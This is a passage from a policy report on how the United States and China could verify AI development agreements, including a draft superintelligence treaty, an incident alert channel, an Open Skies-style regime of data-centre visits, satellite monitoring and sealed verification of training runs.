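A stricter limit of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. Even the higher limit is far below what companies use to train frontier AI today, so the treaty would end that work. The council that supervises the inspectors could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

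A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would carry out the inspections. States would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities declared to the agency. Three ordinary servers with eight chips each in one building would exceed this threshold. If a state's chips were in too many places for inspectors to monitor, the agency could require the state to consolidate them.

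The two thresholds fit each other fairly well, though not perfectly. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running without a break at that theoretical maximum, the largest cluster that a developer could keep undeclared would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the ban on new models. It would reach the stricter limit for further training in about 73 days and the reporting threshold in about a week. Real training runs are slower than this, perhaps by half or more. Even so, someone with a small undeclared cluster could break the reporting rule in weeks and the limit on further training within a year, and inspectors who visited only declared facilities would not notice. The draft's thresholds are avowedly guesses, and the agency could change them.

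The draft treats information in almost the opposite way to Open Skies, under which members shared pictures. The agency would keep what it learned about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would have to give all members enough information to judge for themselves. A developer would probably find this easier to accept, because its rivals would not get its methods. But a nervous government would have to trust the agency when it reported nothing. Members would keep the right to watch each other with their own satellites, aircraft and other means, which might reassure them somewhat.

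The agency would also be harder to obstruct than the Consultative Commission, where one party can block almost anything. The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could approve an inspection of a suspected site, so neither the United States nor China could prevent one alone. This may appeal to governments that remember how easily the Open Skies parties deadlocked, but the powers with the most to hide would have to agree to it first. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

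Baker would start with a weak system and strengthen it over time. The draft treaty's annotations acknowledge that governments might prefer smaller steps that only keep a shutdown possible, but advise against them because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. Nuclear history supports Baker's view of what states will accept, but it can't show whether states have as little time to act as the case for the draft treaty assumes.

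### Publishing everything

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public, which would make much of the inspectors' work unnecessary. In the scenario, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the others' chips if the deal broke down. Larsen and his co-authors recommend this plan, which they call "Plan A", but don't predict that it will happen.

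This resembles the exchange of military blueprints that Eisenhower proposed in 1955 more than the aerial inspection he proposed alongside it. A rival can read what a company publishes, but it also needs a way to find out what the company left out. *AI 2040* therefore comes with separate plans for verification and for dealing with covert projects. Publication would help rivals look for such projects, because foreign researchers who understood the state of the art would have a better idea of what a secret project might be trying to do.

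Plan A accepts the security loss that comes with transparency, because it intends for rivals to catch up. It argues that the leader would lose little, since it expects the winner of a race to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to use its lead to slow down for safety. The American government sees its lead as much more valuable. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

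Someone who agrees with Bessent could still see some merit in publishing research, because the United States would give away less than it might seem if it kept its advantage in chips. But the published methods would help rivals get more out of their own chips, and the United States could not take those methods back if the deal failed, whereas it could stop inspectors from returning.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

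The two governments have so far chosen the most modest design. During trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the proposal. The Chinese commerce ministry described the discussion as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

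Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two agreements but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be before either side used the channel, or what they would tell each other.

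On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described such a system as something the United States would propose, which suggests that the leaders had settled little beyond the principle.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would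 happen after an alert.

Neither part of this arrangement would show one government how far the other's AI had progressed. The channel is for accidents, and from an exchange of testing methods China would learn how Americans test a model, but not the results. A government that feared a sudden breakthrough by its rival would therefore know little more than before. The agreement could still help keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

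### What an alert would be worth

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese bank's computers. Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the break-in (all percentages here are invented). If it was an accident, Washington learns the facts in time in 80 per cent of cases and then always sends an alert. If Washington ordered the break-in, it falsely reports an accident 40 per cent of the time.

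Out of 1,000 such break-ins, 700 are accidents, and Washington sends honest alerts about 560 of them. The other 300 are attacks, and it sends false alerts about 120. An alert therefore lowers the chance that Beijing is facing an attack from 30 per cent to 120/680, or about 18 per cent. Silence raises it to 180/320, or about 56 per cent, so Beijing has more reason for alarm when it hears nothing than it did before the channel existed.

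If Washington learns of only 40 per cent of accidents in time, the 1,000 break-ins produce 280 honest alerts and 120 false ones. The chance of an attack after an alert is then 120/400, or 30 per cent, the same as Beijing's estimate before the alert. The alert therefore doesn't help Beijing distinguish an attack from an accident, even though Washington reported every accident it knew about.

One objection to the September agreement is that neither government yet collects the information it would need to share. A company has to notice that something has gone wrong, recognise that it is serious and tell an official, who then has to reach whoever runs the channel. Without a rule on when it must report, the company may spend days investigating first, or keep the matter quiet to protect its reputation. An observation flight does not depend on how well the host knows its own territory, because the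 visitors take their own pictures.

The channel could still be useful despite this objection. Chinese officials could use it to ask whether an attack came from an American laboratory, and American officials might then try to find out. Officials on both sides can also call their own companies. But an improvised search takes time, and an alert is meant to arrive before the other side responds.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin opinion article of 24 November 2026, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If developers had to test their models and report the results to their own government, each side would at least have something to exchange. Bessent's offer to compare testing practices could be a step towards such duties, but it would not oblige any company to test anything. Trump had also said in September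 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The Shenzhen meeting and after

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major military operation may start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing between two targets, while the second might require only that a general approve the campaign.

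VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but vaguer, and the two do not amount to a common text. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

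In November 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed something similar three years earlier. The new understanding covers far more decisions, which makes it harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An observer would have trouble telling whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

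The two presidents also left themselves free to compete. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out anything like the agency in the draft treaty while he is in office. At a press conference on 20 November he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that can still want a telephone line for accidents, but he has much less reason to let his rival see his own side's progress.

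Trade officials remain in charge of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November, and named Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as joint chairs of the first round. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who already meet regularly. But this also ties AI safety to a relationship with many other disputes, and one over tariffs could easily delay talks about incidents.

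Chips are the most difficult of those disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If China is that far behind, it has a reason like the old Soviet one to keep American visitors out of its data centres, since they would see how little was there. But if it is closer than Bessent thinks, it may want to hide that too, because Washington could respond with tighter controls.

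## Which treaty rules an AI observation regime could copy

Reciprocal visits would let American and Chinese officials see inside each other's data centres, which the incident channel and the dialogue do not. Many of the rules that let suspicious governments accept observation flights could also work for these visits. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) called for an "open sky revival" for AI after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the treaty's standard sensors and the host's right to supply the aircraft as an example of how rivals can reduce uncertainty.

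The sample regime below states the suggestion as rules. No government has proposed this regime, and the table marks which terms come from the treaty and which are invented. An observation visit is a limited, announced visit by one party to a data centre or laboratory in another party's territory.

### A sample regime

| Rule | Terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | Each party gives the others a confidential list of its AI data centres and laboratories above an agreed size | Invented |
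| **Quotas** | The United States and China each accept 42 visits a year and may make as many; others have smaller quotas | Treaty |
| **Cap** | No party makes more than half of the visits another must accept | Treaty |
| **Notice** | 72 hours before arrival; visitors name the site 24 hours before they enter | Treaty intervals |
| **Choice of site** | Any site on the list, without giving a reason | Treaty, adapted |
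| **Unlisted buildings** | Four extra visits a year | Invented |
| **Escorts** | Host staff accompany the visitors throughout | Treaty, adapted |
| **Instruments** | Both sides inspect them; the host may supply its own approved set | Treaty, adapted |
| **Results** | A one-page finding for every party; full readings for visitor and host | Invented |
| **Small states** | Two of the ten places on each team | Invented |
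| **Commission** | All parties, in permanent session | Treaty, adapted |
| **Trial visits** | At least one in each direction before signature | Canadian and Hungarian practice |

Open Skies did not need a list of sites, because a crew could photograph whatever lay along its route, but observers who visit buildings need addresses. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that international nuclear inspectors use and suggests a more detailed list. Companies would itemise the chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre, and the body receiving the list would keep it confidential. She rates this as hard to achieve soon because no central body has the power to demand it. In the sample regime, governments would have to give the list to each other, so they could start without such a body, but each would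 still need the power to get the information from its own companies.

Equal quotas avoid singling out either government as a suspect, but they don't make the two countries equally visible. If the United States listed 100 sites and China listed 50, and each country received 42 visits, any one American site would be about half as likely to be visited as a Chinese one. China could reasonably ask for more visits to American sites.

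The two-step notice balances both sides' needs by giving the host three days to check passports and arrange escorts, but only one day's warning of where the visitors are going. The host can cover screens in a day but can't empty a hall full of chips. However, an operator could stop a training run in minutes.

Escorts matter more in a building than on an overflight, because a visitor standing beside a server could tamper with it, while a camera crew thousands of metres up can't touch anything below. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work gives a malicious participant chances to do harm, such as planting a back door in shared infrastructure. Escorts also protect honest visitors, who would otherwise struggle to answer an accusation of sabotage if the machines later failed.

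Joint inspection of instruments addresses two fears: that a visitor's equipment does more than its owner admits, and that a host has rigged the equipment it supplies. The 1987 missile treaty is a good precedent. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm, and researchers who study the inner workings of models do not yet have methods the whole field would accept as conclusive.

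The sample regime therefore starts with things that visitors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none are removed. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Two hostile governments could agree on the number of chips, although it would reveal little about what the chips are doing.

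Better instruments could come later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run checks without exposing private information. According to the report, rules about computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could become so with a few years of serious work. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But the equipment would still have to be built and installed, and both governments would have to trust it.

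Letting visitors choose the site prevents a host from showing them only a model facility. It doesn't help if the host leaves a site off the list, so the regime adds four visits to unlisted buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden clusters in satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, then inspecting the suspect buildings. Registering chips would help too. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspections. If a factory's records showed 100,000 chips sold to a company whose listed sites held 70,000, visitors would know to ask about the other 30,000.

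The parties would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of remote observation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows such a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The paper also notes that intelligence supplied by governments led international inspectors to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. A state can still refuse such a demand, but its refusal would be public.

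Under Open Skies, even a small state such as Portugal could open its territory to flights in return for flights of its own. A small state without a large AI data centre has nothing to open, so a rule that countries may make only as many visits as they accept would give it none. The sample regime instead reserves places for such countries on other parties' teams. Their officers would see the site for themselves, and a rival would find it harder to dismiss a finding that a third country had witnessed.

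An agency limited to allies would be easier to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese antagonism, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency might develop good inspection methods. But its inspectors would work in friendly countries, and NATO members never considered it worthwhile to fly over one another under the Open Skies Treaty.

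A standing commission like the treaty's would let officials settle disputes over problems such as a broken instrument or a late arrival before they reached presidents. It could also update technical rules without sending the whole agreement back for ratification, which matters more for AI than it did for aerial cameras.

Trial visits could begin without a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends the more modest step of using the US government's dialogue with China to develop guidelines on rapidly advancing AI and prepare verification measures. Each country could let the other visit one data centre with nothing secret in it. The visitors would learn nothing important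 about their rival's progress, but both sides would find out how long it takes to count a hall of chips and which requests a company's lawyers object to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also includes a phase of trial inspections, and would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. Washington and Moscow prepared for nuclear verification in a similar way during the Cold War, with a Joint Verification Experiment.

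### What 42 visits would catch

Suppose that visitors draw each site at random from the list, and that a site can come up more than once. In a training run lasting 90 days, there is time for about 42 × 90/365 ≈ 10.4 visits. If the list has *N* sites, the chance that visitors come at least once to the site where the run is taking place is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^10.4.

This is about 19 per cent with 50 sites and 2 per cent with 500. The next table shows what other quotas would achieve.

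| Visits a year | 50 sites | 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10% | 1% |
| 42 | 19% | 2% |
| 84 | 34% | 4% |
| 420 | 88% | 19% |

The row for 21 visits covers a single rival that makes as many visits as the cap allows. If the United States made half of the visits to China and learned nothing about the rest, it would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching a given site during the run. Sharing the findings would raise that to 19 per cent with no extra visits.

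These are only the chances of visiting the right site. If visitors recognised an undeclared run only half the time, the chance of catching it among 50 sites would fall to about 10 per cent. Random visits are more likely to catch a long-running programme. Over a full year, 42 visits would have a 57 per cent chance of reaching any given site among 50, so a developer could probably hide one secret run but would find it risky to continue.

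Nuclear inspectors visit more often. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility. At that rate, 50 data centres would receive about 115 visits a year, and any given centre would have a 44 per cent chance of a visit within 90 days.

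Better targeting would help more than a larger quota. If other evidence narrowed the search to ten likely sites, the original 42 visits would reach the right one with a probability of 66 per cent. With 500 possible sites and no such evidence, matching that probability would take about 2,200 visits a year. Some of this evidence is already public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish about their data centres. Krawec suggests a public database of company announcements, patents, chip shipments and news reports, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

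But if visitors went only to the ten most likely sites, a host would know that the others would not be visited. If they instead sent 32 visits to those ten and drew the other ten visits from the whole list of 50, the chance of reaching a given likely site would fall from 66 to 59 per cent, and each of the other forty would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a visit. That seems a reasonable trade-off.

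The length of the list depends on the minimum size at which a party must declare a site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train frontier AI doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, frontier training would use 64 times as much compute after three years. If the minimum size were fixed at signature, the list would come to include many sites that no longer mattered, and could grow from 50 towards 500. The commission should raise the minimum every year or require each party to declare its 50 largest sites.

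A higher limit, however, lets larger sites stay off the list. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If a developer spread a run over five of the 50 listed sites, the chance that visitors reached at least one of them would rise to 66 per cent, but they would see only part of the run. If the developer used sites too small to be listed, only the four extra visits could find the run.

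### Broad visits and deep audits

Under a visit quota, visitors can look at a site without saying what they expect to find. Evaluators who work with AI companies have much closer access to the technology but less freedom to explore.

For a report on the risk of humans losing control of AI, METR, an organisation that assesses frontier AI, obtained information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of its evaluators describes the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to plan the report's argument first, then write questions with an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, which all four companies denied, but not for a detailed description of their training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact whatever they chose, and for months only a few people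 at METR could discuss the material. The evaluator's friend compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

This procedure can test suspicions that the evaluators already have, but it is poor at finding problems that nobody has thought of. An Open Skies crew, by contrast, could photograph an entire base without suspecting anything in particular, but it could not see inside the hangars. The sample visits would have a similar limit. A team could establish that a building held 50,000 chips running at full power and still not know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

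More access would help, but auditors cannot yet rule out that a company has deceived them about something important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule out such deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. A customer might accept less than the highest level, but a government worried about a rival's secret project probably would not.

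The sample regime could use broad visits to decide which sites need a deeper audit. If the number of chips or the power consumption at a site exceeded the declaration by more than 10 per cent, the visiting party could demand an audit. The auditors would see records of how the company had allocated its compute and would interview staff, both of which Brundage and colleagues include in the access auditors need. They could also ask ten questions without justifying them. These terms are invented, and companies would dislike the ten questions most. But companies would find ten questions about one site, after a measured discrepancy, much easier to accept than a general right to ask anything.

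The findings should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. A visitor's chip count would stay accurate longer, perhaps 90 days, because moving hardware takes time. Without an expiry date, a government could keep citing a reassuring visit long after it stopped being informative.

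The sample regime could guarantee each government's testers the same access to a rival's public models as paying customers have. This would add some depth and impose almost no burden. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, AI Futures Project's companion to Plan A, argues that people learn much more from using a model directly than from reading evaluation results or a general description. Testers would learn how capable the released models were, but nothing about models that a company had kept to itself.

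### Residents or an international inspectorate

A treaty can also let inspectors live beside a site for years instead of making short visits. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the inspectors watched every truck leaving the gate to confirm that none was carrying an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Whereas these inspectors worked for one side, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, employs about a hundred international civil servants to inspect on behalf of all the members of its treaty.

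Resident inspectors solve the problem of timing, because the host cannot wait for them to leave before breaking the rules. They also need to see very little. A missile is large and has to leave by the gate, so the American inspectors at Votkinsk could do their job without learning everything that went on inside. In an AI regime, the arrangement would be particularly useful for checking that chips do not leave a data centre for an undeclared one, though it would not stop anyone from sending model weights out over a cable.

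Resident inspectors take much more staff time than visits, however. Keeping 30 people at one site for a year, including weekends, takes almost 11,000 working days, while all 42 visits in the sample regime, with teams of ten staying for five days, would take 2,100. Putting residents at 50 sites would require 1,500 people. The nuclear powers later gave up resident inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the first START treaty on long-range missiles kept inspectors at certain facilities around the clock, but the New START treaty, signed in 2010, relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges instead.

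An international inspectorate can treat every member alike, and its findings are harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, fewer than half of the mechanisms (47 per cent) used inspectors from an international institution. Open Skies, in which more than thirty states observed one another directly, was therefore not unusual.

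Institutional inspectors also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. Such monitoring suits AI well because a camera in a data centre can keep recording after the inspectors leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new organisation that would rely on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backup.

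An international AI inspectorate would be difficult to staff. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it loses experienced people. National teams would face similar competition for engineers. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the US government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million. At $500,000 each, that would pay for thirty engineers, as many people as the Votkinsk team had, with nothing left for equipment.

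An inspectorate also depends on governments being willing to use it. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not done so when the violator has a powerful protector. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Small states would then avoid a quarrel with the United States or China, but someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual.

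Direct visits by national teams seem the better start for a regime built around two rivals. American and Chinese officials could inspect each other's sites, and neither government would have to trust an organisation that does not exist yet. A small international staff could maintain the instruments, choose sites at random and keep the records. Resident inspectors would make sense at the two or three largest sites in each country, where missing one training run would matter most. If many more states joined, mutual visits would become hard to organise, and the international staff could take over more of them.

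### Repairs for known faults

Disputes over the treaty show where an AI observation regime would need different rules. All the rule changes suggested below were invented for this report, and none could force a government to cooperate.

Restrictions on flights, such as Russia's limit over Kaliningrad, tended to last because the other parties could not remove them without the host's agreement. Under the sample regime, a host may restrict visits to a site for safety reasons, but the restriction ends after 60 days unless every party agrees to extend it. The host must also allow two replacement visits within 30 days for each visit it refuses. This would be unfair to an honest host dealing with a fire or flood, but such cases would probably be rare.

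A party that is refused a visit may withhold the same number of visits in return, but it may not invent new restrictions, as the United States did over Hawaii. A determined government could still refuse every visit, but the parties would then be arguing about the number of missed visits, which they can count, rather than about reasons for restrictions, such as airport traffic.

An AI observation regime needs a faster way to approve new instruments than the treaty had. Any one participant could hold up approval by refusing, and the United States twice did this to Russian aircraft with digital cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an instrument could stop being useful during a delay like the eight months Russia waited for its An-30B.

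In the sample regime, the commission limits what an instrument may reveal, much as the treaty limits ground resolution, and publishes a test for compliance. An instrument that passes becomes available after 30 days unless a quarter of the parties object on technical grounds. A party that still has doubts may insist on the older instrument at its own sites for one year. This would let it protect its secrets without restricting what other parties may use elsewhere.

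The dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped all parties' quota flights in 2018. To keep a dispute between two parties from having that effect, the sample agreement would include a permanent table of visits that takes effect every January without a meeting or a vote. Parties could change the table by common consent but could not block it. A dispute between two parties would stop only the visits between them.

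Other parties could then make the missing visits. The Open Skies Treaty lets a party transfer its flights to another party if the state to be overflown agrees. The sample regime does not require the host's agreement, so that a host gains nothing by quarrelling with its most suspicious visitor. The regime would have to waive the half-quota cap in such cases, since otherwise there might be no one left to make the visits.

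It is harder to stop results from leaking to a state that has left, as Russia feared would happen in 2020. The sample regime limits the damage by giving most parties only a one-page finding, with the number of chips rounded to the nearest thousand and any discrepancy noted. If a party leaves, each state it used to visit may also require visitors to seal their full readings at the end of a visit and open them only to settle a dispute in the commission.

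This would disadvantage small states, which would have to judge a finding without seeing the evidence behind it. It would also not stop visitors from talking to their allies. But a former member would receive only fragments of the information, whereas under Open Skies it could have received complete copies of the pictures, so it would have more reason to rejoin.

A developer could complete two 90-day training runs in the six months between a state's notice of withdrawal and its departure, so the sample regime doubles the rate of visits to that state during this period. With 42 visits in six months, each of 50 sites would have a 57 per cent chance of being visited, compared with 35 per cent at the usual rate. The departing government could keep the visitors out, as Russia in effect did with its quarantine rules in early 2021, but the other states would then have six months' warning that it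 had stopped cooperating.

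## What observation of AI development could not show or could not safely reveal

The sample regime corrects faults in the treaty's rules, but it still relies on data centres being similar enough to air bases. Air bases belong to governments and change slowly, whereas an AI data centre usually belongs to a company, and the models inside it can improve within months. A visitor with enough access to a data centre could also leave with what the host most wants to protect, while photographing an aircraft does not let anyone take it.

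### What a data centre looks like from above

Anyone who can pay for satellite images can already watch the largest AI data centres. *Methodology*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, explains how its analysts use these images to estimate the number of chips inside. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much power the building can use. The analysts divide that by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for other equipment, to estimate the number of chips.

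At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. It estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch needs images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less to see such details clearly. These images are somewhat less sharp than the treaty's 30-centimetre limit allowed.

Epoch expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A mistake about the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. For a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the method at first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

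Satellite data can sometimes also show whether a site is running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument that measures air pollution every hour to track emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with roughly 770,000 chips. Emissions rose as the plant increased its output, eventually far above the level the researchers expected from its permit. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the instrument could not make out a single building. But the technique works only if the site burns its own gas, and many data centres take their power from the grid.

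Satellite images of AI data centers do not show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that companies may use these sites to experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. A company can switch between these uses without changing anything a satellite can see. The Open Skies parties also had to guess at intentions from photographs, but they knew what the equipment in them, such as tanks, was for.

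Better access would narrow the uncertainty. A chip count sets a ceiling on how much computing a site can do, power readings show how hard the chips are working, and usage records list which jobs ran and on how many chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". At 990 trillion operations a second for each H100, the most the site could perform over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) is

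199,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

The ceiling is the same whether Google uses all the operations to train one new model or to answer millions of users. If power readings showed that the chips were busy only half the time, the ceiling would fall to about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If usage records then accounted for 90 per cent of those, about 7.7 × 10²⁵ would remain unexplained. That is too few to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations at this site, but it is 77 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A rule about only the very largest runs could therefore rely on much less complete evidence than the draft treaty would need.

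Training and serving customers can load the chips in different patterns, so power readings could help inspectors tell them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds these readings too coarse to settle the question by themselves, and Scher and Thiergart think the method would work poorly against a state trying to mislead the inspectors.

One proposal is to limit what a data center can do. An operator could connect chips in groups of, say, 128 that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers but not to combine thousands of chips in one large training run. Inspectors could then check the cables without having to interpret the computations. This is probably the best answer to the limits of observation, but it goes further than Open Skies did, because the owner would have to give up using those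 chips for frontier training.

### Checking a model without copying it

Unlike a photograph of a tank, a copy of a model's weights gives a rival the thing itself. Even learning how a company trained the model may help a rival build something similar.

The treaty's 30-centimetre limit on image resolution worked because observers could identify a tank from an image that revealed little about how to build one. Similarly, a chip count rounded to the nearest thousand is still useful. A training run is harder to verify without revealing secrets, because the proof that a company trained a model as it claimed lies in the code, data and weights, and a less detailed version of these would not prove the claim.

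Researchers have therefore proposed letting a machine examine the secrets and limiting what the machine can report. In outline, it would work like this:

1. During training, the host saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspecting state a hash of each one, a short string of characters that changes completely if anything in the snapshot changes. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, but the host can no longer alter the snapshot without being caught.
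2. The inspecting state picks some snapshots at random.
3. The host takes each chosen snapshot into a sealed facility, together with the code and data for the next stretch of training. Computers there repeat that stretch and compare the result with the following snapshot.
4. The facility reports only whether the records passed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement in which the inspecting state provides and secures the computers, so the host cannot rig them. The host controls the room where they are kept, including the cables and everyone who leaves, so the inspecting state cannot carry out the host's secrets.

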